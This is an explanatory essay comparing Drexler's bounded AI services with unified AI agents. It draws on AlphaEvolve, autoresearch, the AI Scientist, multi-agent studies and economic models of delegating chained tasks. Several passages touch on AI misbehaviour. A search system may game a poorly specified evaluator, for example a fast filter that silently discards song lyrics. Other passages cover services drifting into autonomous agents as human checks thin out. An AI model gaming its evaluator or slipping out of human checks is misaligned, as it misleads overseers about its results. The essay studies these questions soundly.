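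AI systems can also supply training data. Drexler listed developing training sets among the AI services in use in 2019, and language models have since made it much easier. A model can write thousands of practice problems with solutions, and another model can learn from them. The employee at the CSET workshop who made practice environments with internal AI tools did a version of this.

Another model can then grade the answers. An AI grader is a very clear example of a bounded service: it receives a question, an answer and perhaps some marking instructions, and returns a score. It can replace many hours of human marking, and developers can use the scores to train the next model. This creates a feedback loop, since a better model can make a better grader, but the loop can also pass on errors. If the grader gives high marks to confident nonsense, the new model will learn to produce it.

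In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that tools like these already amount to an early form of recursive improvement, which was previously pictured as one machine modifying itself. In his account, people and many specialised tools gradually remove bottlenecks in research. Better experiment tracking helps researchers learn from past work, faster training lets them run more experiments, and some of the results improve the tools. The gain from removing any one bottleneck is modest, but removing all of them would be revolutionary.

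Drexler is more confident in the 2025 essay than in the 2019 report, and now treats the full automation of research tasks as certain, with only the timing in question. But his examples mostly show that individual tasks now take less effort, and he doesn't measure how much faster the field as a whole has moved. Even if every example is right, the last few bottlenecks could remain for decades.

### Would one integrated system work better?

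The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the 2019 report in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* (Shah, 2019). He agreed that services would probably arrive before AGI, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single AGI agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one.

Shah's reason was the history of neural networks. Engineers used to build image recognition systems from separately designed components, such as one to detect edges and another to classify shapes. Networks that learned the whole task from examples, from raw image to final label, did better. AI researchers call this end-to-end training, which is different from doing a research project end to end. The same shift happened in language processing, and Shah thought it was happening in robotics.

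Drexler anticipated this objection. He says end-to-end training works well when there is one task and one measure of success, but a general system has to do many things for many purposes. Even a single task can benefit from what a system learns elsewhere. For example, children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on driving may handle this badly. A system that can also draw on a separate model of human behaviour may handle it better, because that model may have learned from playgrounds that children chase balls.

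Both of them had a point. Language models learn a huge range of tasks just by predicting the next piece of text, because the text covers so many subjects. This supports Shah's view. But the image recognition example is about the best way to build a system for one task. It is little evidence about whether the same system should also manage the chips and decide which experiments to run. An AI company could train every service end to end and still keep the services separate.

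Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, called the ideas important in *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts, and putting the parts together for a new task takes a broad understanding of the world. If many services end up needing the same abilities, merging them may be more efficient.

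One reply is that nobody has to divide the work in advance. In Drexler's account, a suite can match tasks to services during the work, so it could respond to a surprising result by calling on a service that no one had planned to use. He adds in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that coordination is just another task.

If this reply is right, the coordinating service in the project on training data would have to notice that the loss of exact recall was odd, connect it with the filter, judge whether it was worth another training run, and then order one. A service that could do this reliably would have much of what makes a researcher valuable. So Ngo's objection is serious for a suite that runs by itself. It is less serious for a composite, where a person can make the connection, though that person can't be absent for long.

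Human oversight can also cause delays. The blogger Peter McCluskey takes the example of curing cancer, where Drexler wants people to break the problem into narrower goals and check them. McCluskey guesses that this checking might delay a cure by hours to months compared with leaving the work to an AGI agent. He can't think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but he finds this one uncomfortably close.

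### Large lumps and small ones

The economist Robin Hanson discusses all these critics in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019). By a "lump" he means a set of tasks that one big service does much more efficiently than many small ones could. If AI services come in big lumps, we may get a few very powerful systems whose goals we should worry about. If the lumps are small, the world will look more like the one Drexler describes.

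Hanson expects AI services to come in small lumps. He compares the fear of a single dominant AI with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a handful of giant firms. Economists have studied why this didn't happen. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract for an outside supplier. Otherwise buying tends to be more efficient, and firms stay smaller. Hanson also thinks that newcomers to software overestimate how easy it is to build large systems without much internal structure. He had argued on similar grounds that one AI system was unlikely to race ahead of the world through sudden self-improvement, because innovation rarely arrives in such large pieces.

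Hanson's analogy may count against small lumps in the case of research. Research needs close coordination, and it is hard to write a contract for a discovery when nobody knows what it will be. By his test, then, an AI company should keep most of its research in-house, which is what the leading companies do. But a company can own all the services without merging them into one system, just as large firms still have separate departments.

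The range of tasks a single system can do also doesn't determine how suddenly progress happens. A general system could improve gradually over many years, and a suite of small services could improve abruptly if someone found a better training method that worked for all of them. Drexler thinks thorough automation needs no technological discontinuity, and *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a gradual accumulation of tools, but he believes the pace could become very fast.

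### General models in narrow roles

In 2019 Drexler wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default" for AI systems, and he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. He expected broad abilities to come from combining systems with narrower abilities. A month after his report came out, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model whose successors turned out to be much more general than he had expected any one system to be. One model can now translate a letter, debug a program and suggest an experiment.

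Drexler also expected competition to keep systems narrow, because developers would cut abilities that cost money and didn't help with the task. An efficient translation system, he reasoned, would never plan a route for a vehicle. But language models are so expensive to train that it makes sense to train one broad model and use it for everything, and the breadth often helps with individual tasks.

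Drexler partly acknowledges the change in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. He writes that a "more integrated kind of generality" is now useful in humanlike roles, such as understanding a task, proposing solutions and judging results. He still expects the wider generality to come from the whole system, with language models using specialised tools and helping to create new ones.

In other ways the models match Drexler's description well. Developers train a model centrally and release it as a fixed version, which can work without changing itself. People then give copies of it bounded roles, such as grading answers, looking for bugs or watching a training run, each with different instructions and tools. Drexler's translation example already allowed for a system with enormous knowledge to be used for a narrow task.

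Drexler thought that developers could count on abilities far from a system's task being "reliably absent". A translation program from 2019, for example, couldn't have run an experiment whatever anyone told it to do. But a language model that grades answers usually also has the ability to write code and plan a project, so the limits on it now come mostly from its instructions, its time and computing budget, and what it has permission to access. Access can still be a firm limit, since a model can't use a file or a chip that it has no way to reach, but a company can change all of these limits within hours.

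## Generality and autonomy, tested on mixed cases

For a language model that only grades answers, "is it general?" has one answer for the model and another for the job. Autonomy is ambiguous in a similar way. One agent might work alone for two days towards a goal that a person fixed exactly, while another chooses its own question but stops every ten minutes for approval. To compare real systems with the two routes, it helps to ask about four properties separately:

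- how wide a range of tasks each component can do
- how wide a range the whole arrangement can do
- how long it works before a person has to decide something
- who chooses the goal

Published scales of autonomy often mix autonomy with generality. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel whose lowest level is a system that can do a single automated task and whose next level is a system that can do a range of them. But the number of tasks a system can do is a matter of generality. The compendium also reports that Morris and colleagues expect autonomy to rise as AI becomes more general. That may usually be true, but a thermostat can do only one thing and runs for years without supervision.

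Two scales designed for research are more useful here because they specify what people still decide. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a system has "closed-loop autonomy" if it chooses and runs experiments by itself, but people set the question and the allowed actions. At the next level, it also comes up with subsidiary questions. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes the development of an open AI model for mathematics and search, reserves its highest level for AI that also identifies the research objectives. The project's main contributors rated how autonomously AI had done each part of their own work, and the ratings ranged from 2 to 4 out of 5. An average would have hidden that range, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) raises the same concern about the company-wide shares that Anthropic reports, which could hide a line of research in which AI leads every task.

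### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person starts by supplying instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores whatever programs the system proposes. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
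2. Language models propose changes to them. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a more powerful one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. Ordinary software runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The best correct programs go back into the database for the next round.

The system also keeps some variety in the database, for example by retaining good programs of different lengths. Nobody has to approve the individual steps of the process, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection, with the language model producing the mutations and the evaluator determining which survive.

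The researcher in the invented project could use AlphaEvolve to speed up her near-duplicate filter. She would supply her current filter and an evaluator that rewards speed and penalises missed duplicates. If she forgot to penalise the loss of song lyrics, AlphaEvolve might well find a very fast filter that discards all the lyrics.

Much of the human work therefore goes into the evaluator. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) says that people have to design an "unhackable" one by hand, and that their advice in the prompt can significantly affect the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead to valid solutions. Google DeepMind, however, says it set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours. These claims are compatible because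 writing down a goal is much quicker than discovering what was wrong with it.

AlphaEvolve has improved the computing systems that Google uses to build AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports these gains:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Assignment of jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute on average |
| A matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini | 23% faster, reducing Gemini's training time by 1% |
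| FlashAttention, a routine used in many language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in an upcoming AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits |

Optimising a routine of this kind used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in chip design. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

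These are the company's own figures, and it had every reason to choose its best examples. But even taken at face value, they show how much a gain can shrink on its way from one component to the whole. Suppose the matrix routine took up a fraction *p* of Gemini's training time and now runs 1.23 times as fast. The saving is then

*p* × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19*p*.

For this to equal 1% of training time, *p* must be about 5%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a real but very small feedback loop in which Gemini helped shorten Gemini's training time.

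### Autoresearch and the AI Scientist

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch in 2026. It has three important files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and neither the person nor the agent changes it. The agent edits the second, which contains a small language model and its training code. The person edits the third, which contains instructions in plain English.

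The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, and checks how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The score is the number of bits needed to encode each byte of that text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The agent saves any improvements and tries something else. Garry's List, a website that covered the release, points out that the fixed time limit allows a fair comparison between very different designs.

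Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let the agent run for two days, and that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. (At five minutes each, 700 experiments would take 58 hours, so either some ended early or the run lasted more than 48 hours.) The same 20 changes reduced the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. That test matters because a change can help in a five-minute run on a tiny model and do nothing for a bigger one. Karpathy's larger model was still small, though, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

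Autoresearch works much like a junior researcher day to day. It comes up with an idea, tests it, looks at the result and comes up with another, for two days without supervision. But its goal is as narrow as AlphaEvolve's, since it only has to reduce one number. It couldn't decide that the number was a bad measure and that the company should study something else.

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic collaborators, covers more of the research cycle. Its language models propose an idea for a machine learning study, write the code, run the experiments and write a paper about the results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind, which produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop.

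Each stage of such a pipeline resembles a service, because it does a specific job on what the previous stage produced and passes on the result. But the pipeline as a whole goes from an idea to a paper, which is more like what a researcher does. It can also choose its own question within a topic that people give it. It is likely to be weakest when something unexpected happens. For example, if the analysis showed a strange loss of exact recall, the system could return to the design of the filter only if its builders had provided a way to go back.

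### One manager, or one person with fifty copies

In another common arrangement, a manager agent receives a large task, splits it up and gives the parts to sub-agents, which are often copies of the same general model with different instructions. The manager checks what they return and decides whether to assign them more work. In some designs, it can also overrule them.

Whether this arrangement counts as a worker or a suite of services depends on where we draw the boundary. If a person can give the manager a researcher's whole job and leave, the group is an automated worker. Within the group, though, each sub-agent does a bounded task for a client, which is another AI system. So a suite of services can be a worker, as long as no human has to manage it.

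Now replace the manager with a person who directs fifty copies of the same general model. The components haven't changed at all, but the arrangement has become a composite, because the person chooses the tasks and judges the results. She may also become the slowest part of it. Suppose each copy works alone for *T* minutes and then needs *a* minutes of her attention. She can keep *N* copies busy only if

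*T* ≥ (*N* − 1) × *a*.

With fifty copies and five minutes per decision, *T* has to be at least 245 minutes, so each copy must work for about four hours at a time without her. Otherwise some copies will sit idle, or she will start approving things she hasn't read.

Some work suits this arrangement very well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project that used AI to translate Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The old program shows what each part of the new one should do, so a person directing such a project would face relatively few difficult decisions. A research project with as many lines of code could require many more.

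| Case | Range of each component | Range of the whole | Time before a person decides | Who chooses the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated worker | Broad | Broad | Weeks | An employer sets the aim, and the worker chooses the steps |
| Drexler's suite of services | Mostly narrow | Broad | One bounded task at first, perhaps much longer later | People |
| AlphaEvolve | Broad models, with a narrow evaluator | Anything that a program can express and another program can score | Days | A person, by writing the evaluator |
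| Autoresearch | Broad | Training one small model | Two days in Karpathy's run | A person, by fixing the score |
| The AI Scientist | Broad models in narrow stages | Machine learning studies done on a computer | One paper | People choose the topic, and the system chooses the question |
| Manager agent with sub-agents | Broad | Whatever the manager can divide and check | One assignment | Whoever gives the assignment |
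| One person with fifty copies | Broad | Broad | Hours, if the copies are to stay busy | The person |

All five mixed cases use general models, so the generality of the components no longer distinguishes the two routes much, though in 2019 it looked like the main difference. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch are narrow systems built from general parts, the reverse of Drexler's picture of a general whole built from narrow parts. For example, the language model inside autoresearch could write a business letter, but autoresearch can't. The cases now differ mostly in how long they run without a person and how much of the goal they choose.

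### When dividing the work helps

Agents in a team have to use some of their effort to communicate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined when this is worthwhile by comparing single agents with four kinds of team. The agents in a team either worked separately and pooled their results, debated as equals, reported to a manager, or combined a manager with discussion. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, and the teams had the same tools and total computing budget as the single agents.

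In financial analysis, single agents scored 34.9% on average, while teams with a manager scored 63.1%. A team could look at several sources at once, but a single agent had to go through news and company filings one after another and ran out of time to look at any of them closely.

Planning in the video game Minecraft gave the opposite result. Single agents scored 56.8%, teams with a manager 28.2%, and agents working separately 17.0%. To build a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful.

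Software engineering is closer to AI research, and there the teams did 2% to 15% worse than single agents. I don't put much weight on the exact figures, since each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

The direction is plausible, however, because most of the models were already good at these problems alone. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to do more harm than good once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks. Teams may therefore become less useful for any given task as models improve, although companies will probably give the models harder tasks in response.

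Errors also spread more easily when nobody checks the parts. By a measure based on the agents' records, teams without communication amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a manager. This measure counts the extra work that coordination failures cause, but the rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a mathematical reason why dividing the work can hurt. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the message that one agent in a team writes for the next. If *M* comes entirely from *C*, then

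I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I measures how much one thing tells us about another. In other words, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. A handover note that leaves out the song lyrics is an example.

Tran and Kiela then gave single agents and teams equal thinking budgets, measured in tokens (pieces of text), and asked them questions that require several facts in sequence. Single agents did best or were statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest. The advantage could be slight. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team averaged 38.0%.

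The inequality also has less force in research than it might seem to. It assumes that the agent uses everything in *C* well, but Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when the material is so long or cluttered that a single agent misses things. It also assumes that *M* contains nothing new, but a sub-agent that runs an experiment brings back new information, which is often the reason for using one.

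Even where dividing the work helps, there can be too many agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each when about eight worked together. With more agents, both total tokens and tokens per agent rose. These figures measure token use, not the quality of the applications, but they suggest that a person with fifty copies might do better to split them among six projects than to put them all on one.

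The researcher with the duplicate filter could therefore safely divide the search for a good similarity threshold among copies, because each can test a different value. She should be more reluctant to divide the investigation of the lost recall, because the clue could be anywhere in the project's history.

### Classifying self-improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what each paper's system improves and by who checks the improvement. The system may improve its behaviour in use, its training, the evaluator or the research process. A person may review every change, audit the results of an automatic check, or do neither.

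Nearly all the papers describe what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch are both examples. In open-ended self-improvement, the system would also change the standard by which it judges improvement. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement works best where the check is most reliable, as with a formal proof, and worst where the only check is the model's own judgment. Their survey can't cover work that companies keep secret, so it may miss the most advanced systems.

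They acknowledge that the generality and autonomy axes don't capture who chose a system's objective. A system that improves its own training with no human review would go in the same box whether a person chose its goal or it chose the goal itself.

A scale from 35 Chinese researchers has a similar gap. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) explains that Level 1 AI carries out upgrades that people designed, while Level 5 AI can redesign the improvement process itself. The researchers put 75.4% of 491 papers at the two lowest levels and 5.9% at the highest. But people may still set the objectives and veto releases at Level 5, so we can't tell from the rating whether humans are still involved.

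*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) classifies systems by which part changes: the model, the architecture around it, or assets such as its memory and tools. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), as in Drexler's account, recursive improvement requires only that the improvements from one cycle help to produce the next, so a single AI doesn't have to rewrite itself.

### Would the ability carry over to other fields?

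A system could be excellent at AI research and useless at biology. Toner and colleagues report that participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about how likely this is. Some found it self-evident that AI able to automate AI research would succeed at many other things. Others thought companies would first have to make costly efforts to gather data from each new field and adapt their systems to it.

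Much of this disagreement is about sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task. AI companies have plenty of data about their own research, so they could train a system to do that research well even if it learns slowly. They have far less data about running a factory or a hospital. A sample-efficient system could learn those jobs from a few examples, but a less efficient one would need a large new dataset for each.

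The other issue is trial and error. In many fields, even the best experts can't find the answer by reasoning alone, and have to use the result of one experiment to design the next. If a system needs *n* rounds of experiments and each round takes time *t*, the work will take at least *n* × *t*, however many copies are running. A hundred rounds of autoresearch take a little over eight hours. If each experiment took a week, as growing cells in a laboratory might, a hundred rounds would take almost two years. Higher sample efficiency reduces *n*. Simulations and automated laboratories can reduce *t*, but Toner and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how many fields they will work in.

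AlphaEvolve gives the optimists some support. Google DeepMind's 2026 update reports that it reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and that it helped a model find workable solutions to an electricity grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. But these were computing problems within genetics and energy that came with data and a way to score the answers. They show that the method carries over wherever someone can build a good evaluator, but not that it could run a biology laboratory.

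An automated worker seems more likely than AlphaEvolve to carry over to other fields. To replace a researcher, it would have to deal with surprises and learn new methods on the job, which Cotra argued takes something like human sample efficiency. If she is right, a company with such a worker could have it learn chemistry. But AI research might require less flexibility than she thought, or training on thousands of research problems might produce a specialist that is well prepared but not flexible. In biology, even a brilliant worker would also be slowed by the time cells take to grow.

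A composite's success in AI research is weaker evidence of how it would do in other fields, because people supply some of its flexibility. The researcher who notices the song lyrics knows about language models but may know nothing about proteins. To work on biology, the company would have to hire biologists, build new evaluators and collect new data. Its general models would still be useful, and a suite good at building AI services could build some for biology, but it would need the biologists to explain what a good result looks like.

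## Whether services would turn into workers

A composite keeps people in the work because they supply judgement that the services lack. But people are slow and expensive, so a company might gradually give their share of the work to the services and end up with an automated worker without planning to. Writers on AI have argued about this for more than a decade, at first mainly because of worries about safety.

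In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later coined the term PASTA, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces one of his objections, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change some settings and get another.

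Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two instructions. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the two instructions, so Karnofsky thought they could run even a very capable AI in "tool mode". He expected an AI in this mode to be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

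To help the researcher remove near-duplicates from her training data, a tool would rank ten filters and explain the ranking, whereas an agent would install the best one in the next training run. Drexler's services fall between the two because they can act within limits, for example by running an experiment on a hundred chips. An argument against pure tools might therefore not apply to services.

### A person in the loop

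The best-known argument against tool AI comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One of its two premises is that a person in the loop is slow and costly. If human decisions take up half of a trading system's response time, faster software can at most double the system's speed, and a competitor without the person will beat it.

The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

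Gwern adds that advice is usually just a substitute for what people want. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would rather arrive without having to drive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about advanced AI, gives the same commercial explanation, that laboratories build agents because their users want them.

Trading is a poor guide to research, though, because trades happen in microseconds and experiments can take days. If a training run lasts three days and the researcher spends 20 minutes deciding what to run next, her decision adds less than 0.5% to the total. In autoresearch, the same 20 minutes would make each five-minute cycle five times as long. Removing people is also risky. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of what can happen when software runs too fast for anyone to find the fault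 before the losses mount.

Drexler's chapters on competition deal with the same pressure as Gwern, though without mentioning him. Drexler separates guidance from participation in research, and also tactical decisions from strategic ones. In missile defence or trading, speed matters so much that people will give AI control. In strategy, quality matters more, and an AI system that could make excellent decisions could just as well offer people excellent options. People can also choose a strategy slowly and still respond quickly. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it still provides for an immediate counterstrike.

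On this view, people would choose the research direction while AI systems ran the experiments. That is convincing for big decisions, such as whether to use the new filter in the company's next large model. It is less convincing for the many small judgements, such as whether an odd drop in exact recall deserves another look. These aren't strategic, but they often determine what a project finds. Drexler also suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice", which would keep a person officially in charge but use little of that person's judgement.

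OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher its goal for 2028, so the incentives to automate all of AI research seem to have been stronger than Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) suggested. The review, which discussed Drexler's report, said that automating every part of AI research might be possible in theory but wouldn't be anybody's first choice.

An investor writing on the blog Bayesian Investor (2022) compares AI systems to companies. Investors tend to reward companies for maximising long-run profits, without trying very hard to predict how much they will spend on research. This gives companies the kind of open-ended goal that Drexler wants to keep away from AI services. Monitoring takes effort, and the writer expects people to be tempted to avoid it by making AI systems more agent-like. The writer also suggests, only weakly, that people will postpone the risky parts until the systems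 are superhuman, which isn't very reassuring.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's other premise is that a system learns better if it chooses its own data, computations and experiments. Agents would then outperform tools even if people's time cost nothing.

The near-duplicate filter can illustrate why choosing data helps. Suppose the filter gives each pair of passages a similarity score between 0 and 1, and people would call a pair duplicates above some cutoff. A program has to find that cutoff from pairs the researcher labels by hand. With random pairs, it needs roughly 1,000 labels to locate the cutoff to within about 0.001, because most pairs score too far from the cutoff for their labels to narrow the range much. If the program can choose the pairs, it starts with one that scores 0.5, uses the label to tell which half contains the cutoff, and keeps halving the remaining range in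 the same way. Ten labels are then enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Gwern cites a general result for toy problems like this one, in which the number of labels needed for an acceptable error ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

Choosing computations helps too. Many neural networks have an "attention" mechanism, which concentrates on the most relevant parts of the input, and some can spend longer on harder problems. Experiments helped Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then played against itself, which exposed it to positions that weren't in the human games, and went from professional to superhuman level.

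Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can do everything tools can and sometimes more, since an agent that only communicates is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act. Gwern concedes that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing power to train.

Most of these choices are too small for the premise to count much against services. The program that halves the range chooses its own data, but it stops after ten labels and would make a good bounded service. A language model that only grades answers is also a bounded service, even though it uses attention. Gwern is probably right about learning, but the examples mostly show that good services will make choices within their limits.

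Many of Gwern's examples use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results. Drexler similarly answers that this is a way to build services. Developers can use rewards to train a component, and the finished component doesn't have to go on seeking them.

Gwern's premise is strongest for experiments, because it is hard to say where the choice of experiments should end. A service that chooses the next cutoff to test could also choose the next type of filter, and then the next idea for making training cheaper. If each extension helps, the service will eventually choose its own research questions. A lack of feedback might stop this. A cutoff gets a score within minutes, but it could take months to find out whether a research question was worth asking, so a system would have far fewer results to learn from.

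*Tools want to become agents*, an online essay, makes a separate argument about planning. Suppose a researcher asks an AI tool for the best plan that uses only the resources she controls. The tool is one of those resources, and if it is very capable, the best plan will probably use it. For example, if she asks a planning service how to finish a project soonest, it might recommend letting AI run the project. She could refuse, but she would then have to accept a slower plan.

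### When one long delegation beats six short ones

Even without open-ended goals, services could merge because people don't want to keep stopping to check them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a company that divides a sequence of steps between people and AI. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result, repeating this until the AI succeeds. The company can also let AI do several consecutive steps, called a chain, with a check only at the end.

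Let *t* be the time it takes a person to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and *q* the probability that the AI gets a step right. A single step needs 1/*q* attempts on average, so it takes *t*/*q* of the person's time. A chain succeeds only if every step in it does. With *n* equally difficult steps, it takes an average of

*t* ÷ *q*ⁿ.

A longer chain therefore needs fewer checks but fails more often.

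Suppose building the near-duplicate filter takes six steps, and the researcher needs 20 minutes to do each by hand, or two hours in total. She needs 10 minutes to instruct the AI and check its attempt, whether the attempt covers one step or all six. The table gives the average number of minutes she would spend.

| Chance that AI gets each step right | Six delegations of one step | Two delegations of three steps | One delegation of six steps |
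|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63 | 23 | 14 |
| 90% | 67 | 27 | 19 |
| 80% | 75 | 39 | 38 |
| 70% | 86 | 58 | 85 |
| 60% | 100 | 93 | 214 |
| 50% | 120 | 160 | 640 |

One long delegation takes less time than six short ones if *q*⁵ is more than 1/6, or *q* is above about 70%. At 95%, the long delegation takes less than a quarter of the time of the six short ones. At 60%, the AI gets all six steps right in fewer than one attempt in twenty, and the researcher would finish sooner by doing everything herself. So the pressure to merge services depends heavily on their reliability and will grow as they improve.

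Companies might even give AI some steps that people still do better. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a process has three steps, and the AI succeeds at the middle one only 30% of the time. That step costs 6 units of time by hand and 3.5 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 11.7 with AI, so a person ought to do it. But the step before it costs a person 25 units, and the AI nearly always gets that one right. If the company considers each step separately, a person does the first two and the total cost is 35.4. If AI does all three with one check at the end, the cost is

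4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 15.6.

The company does better to put up with the AI's frequent failures at the middle step than to interrupt the chain for a person.

The order of the steps matters as well. In another example, AI is fairly good at two of four steps and bad at the others. The company hands over the two steps AI is good at if they are next to each other, but uses no AI if they alternate with the steps it is bad at. Research taste is needed throughout a project, often in the middle of engineering, so people might stay involved for longer than we would expect from the share of tasks that AI can do.

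A suite of services could start to resemble a worker suddenly, even if the models improved smoothly. Small improvements in an AI system often make little difference to how a company arranges its work until the system is reliable enough to make a longer chain of services worthwhile.

Demirer and colleagues find patterns consistent with their model in data on occupations and business processes. The steps that AI performs tend to be next to each other, and AI is more likely to do a given step where it also does the neighbouring ones. Neighbouring steps might suit AI for the same reasons, so this doesn't prove that companies are trying to do fewer checks. The economists compared similar steps in different workflows to reduce this problem. They had to use a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order, but got similar results from business processes ordered by practitioners. The data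 cover work in general, so AI research might be different.

A chain still differs from an automated worker, which chooses its own steps. In the model, the steps in a chain are fixed in advance and a person always checks the last one. Companies in the model have a reason to check less often, but none to let AI choose the goals.

### Reasons to keep the checks

The long delegation looks so good partly because the model assumes that checking six steps takes no longer than checking one. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, the long delegation loses its advantage over six short ones once the final check takes more than about 35 minutes. The check will be much shorter if an automatic test can show whether the filter works. But to check an explanation for the loss of exact recall, the researcher might have to go back through the whole project. The model also assumes that she always recognises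 a failure, but a filter that quietly drops song lyrics could pass every test she thought of.

AI could do some of the checking. Drexler wants several independent systems to propose designs and others to look for faults in them. This would help the researcher catch more errors in less time, but it would also make longer chains more attractive, so a person would look at the work at fewer points.

Liability gives companies another reason to keep people involved. Drexler points out that laws and institutional rules already require human oversight in parts of biomedical research, so a company can't save time by leaving it out. A manager responsible for any harm a product does also has good reason to check it before approving it. But most AI experiments take place inside a company, and a failed one usually harms nobody outside it. Liability is therefore a much better reason to involve people in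 deciding whether to release a model than in choosing the next experiment.

Specialised models can also be cheaper. A company that grades a million answers a day might save a lot of money by using a small model that can only grade. This is a good reason to keep the grader separate, but it doesn't rule out an automated worker, which could use the same grader, as a human researcher would.

Security limits have a more direct effect. Drexler lists several ways for developers to constrain a system from outside, such as controlling what information it receives and what it retains from one task to the next. A company might also forbid any agent that edits the training data to approve its own changes. Suppose such limits force the researcher to check the six-step job halfway through. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, the extra check raises her time from 19 minutes to 27. Those eight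 minutes are well spent, because she can inspect the filter before it touches the real data. At 70%, the check saves her time because she catches errors earlier. As AI improves, however, the check adds a larger percentage to her time, and with a perfect system it would double it.

### Whether bounded parts make a bounded whole

A suite of services may exceed its limits even if each service stays within its own. Google Maps shows how this could happen. Each request ends when the route appears on the screen. But Gwern argues that Google is doubtless constantly testing different versions on its users, and that it collects traffic data from drivers as they follow the directions. The whole arrangement affects the roads, gets feedback from them and tends towards whatever increases usage, so Gwern calls it a "secret agent". It can also make traffic worse if too many drivers take the same shortcut.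 The goal of increasing usage comes from what Google's staff decided to measure, but nobody would find it by inspecting the part of the program that scores routes, which is what Karnofsky had in mind when he called Google Maps a tool.

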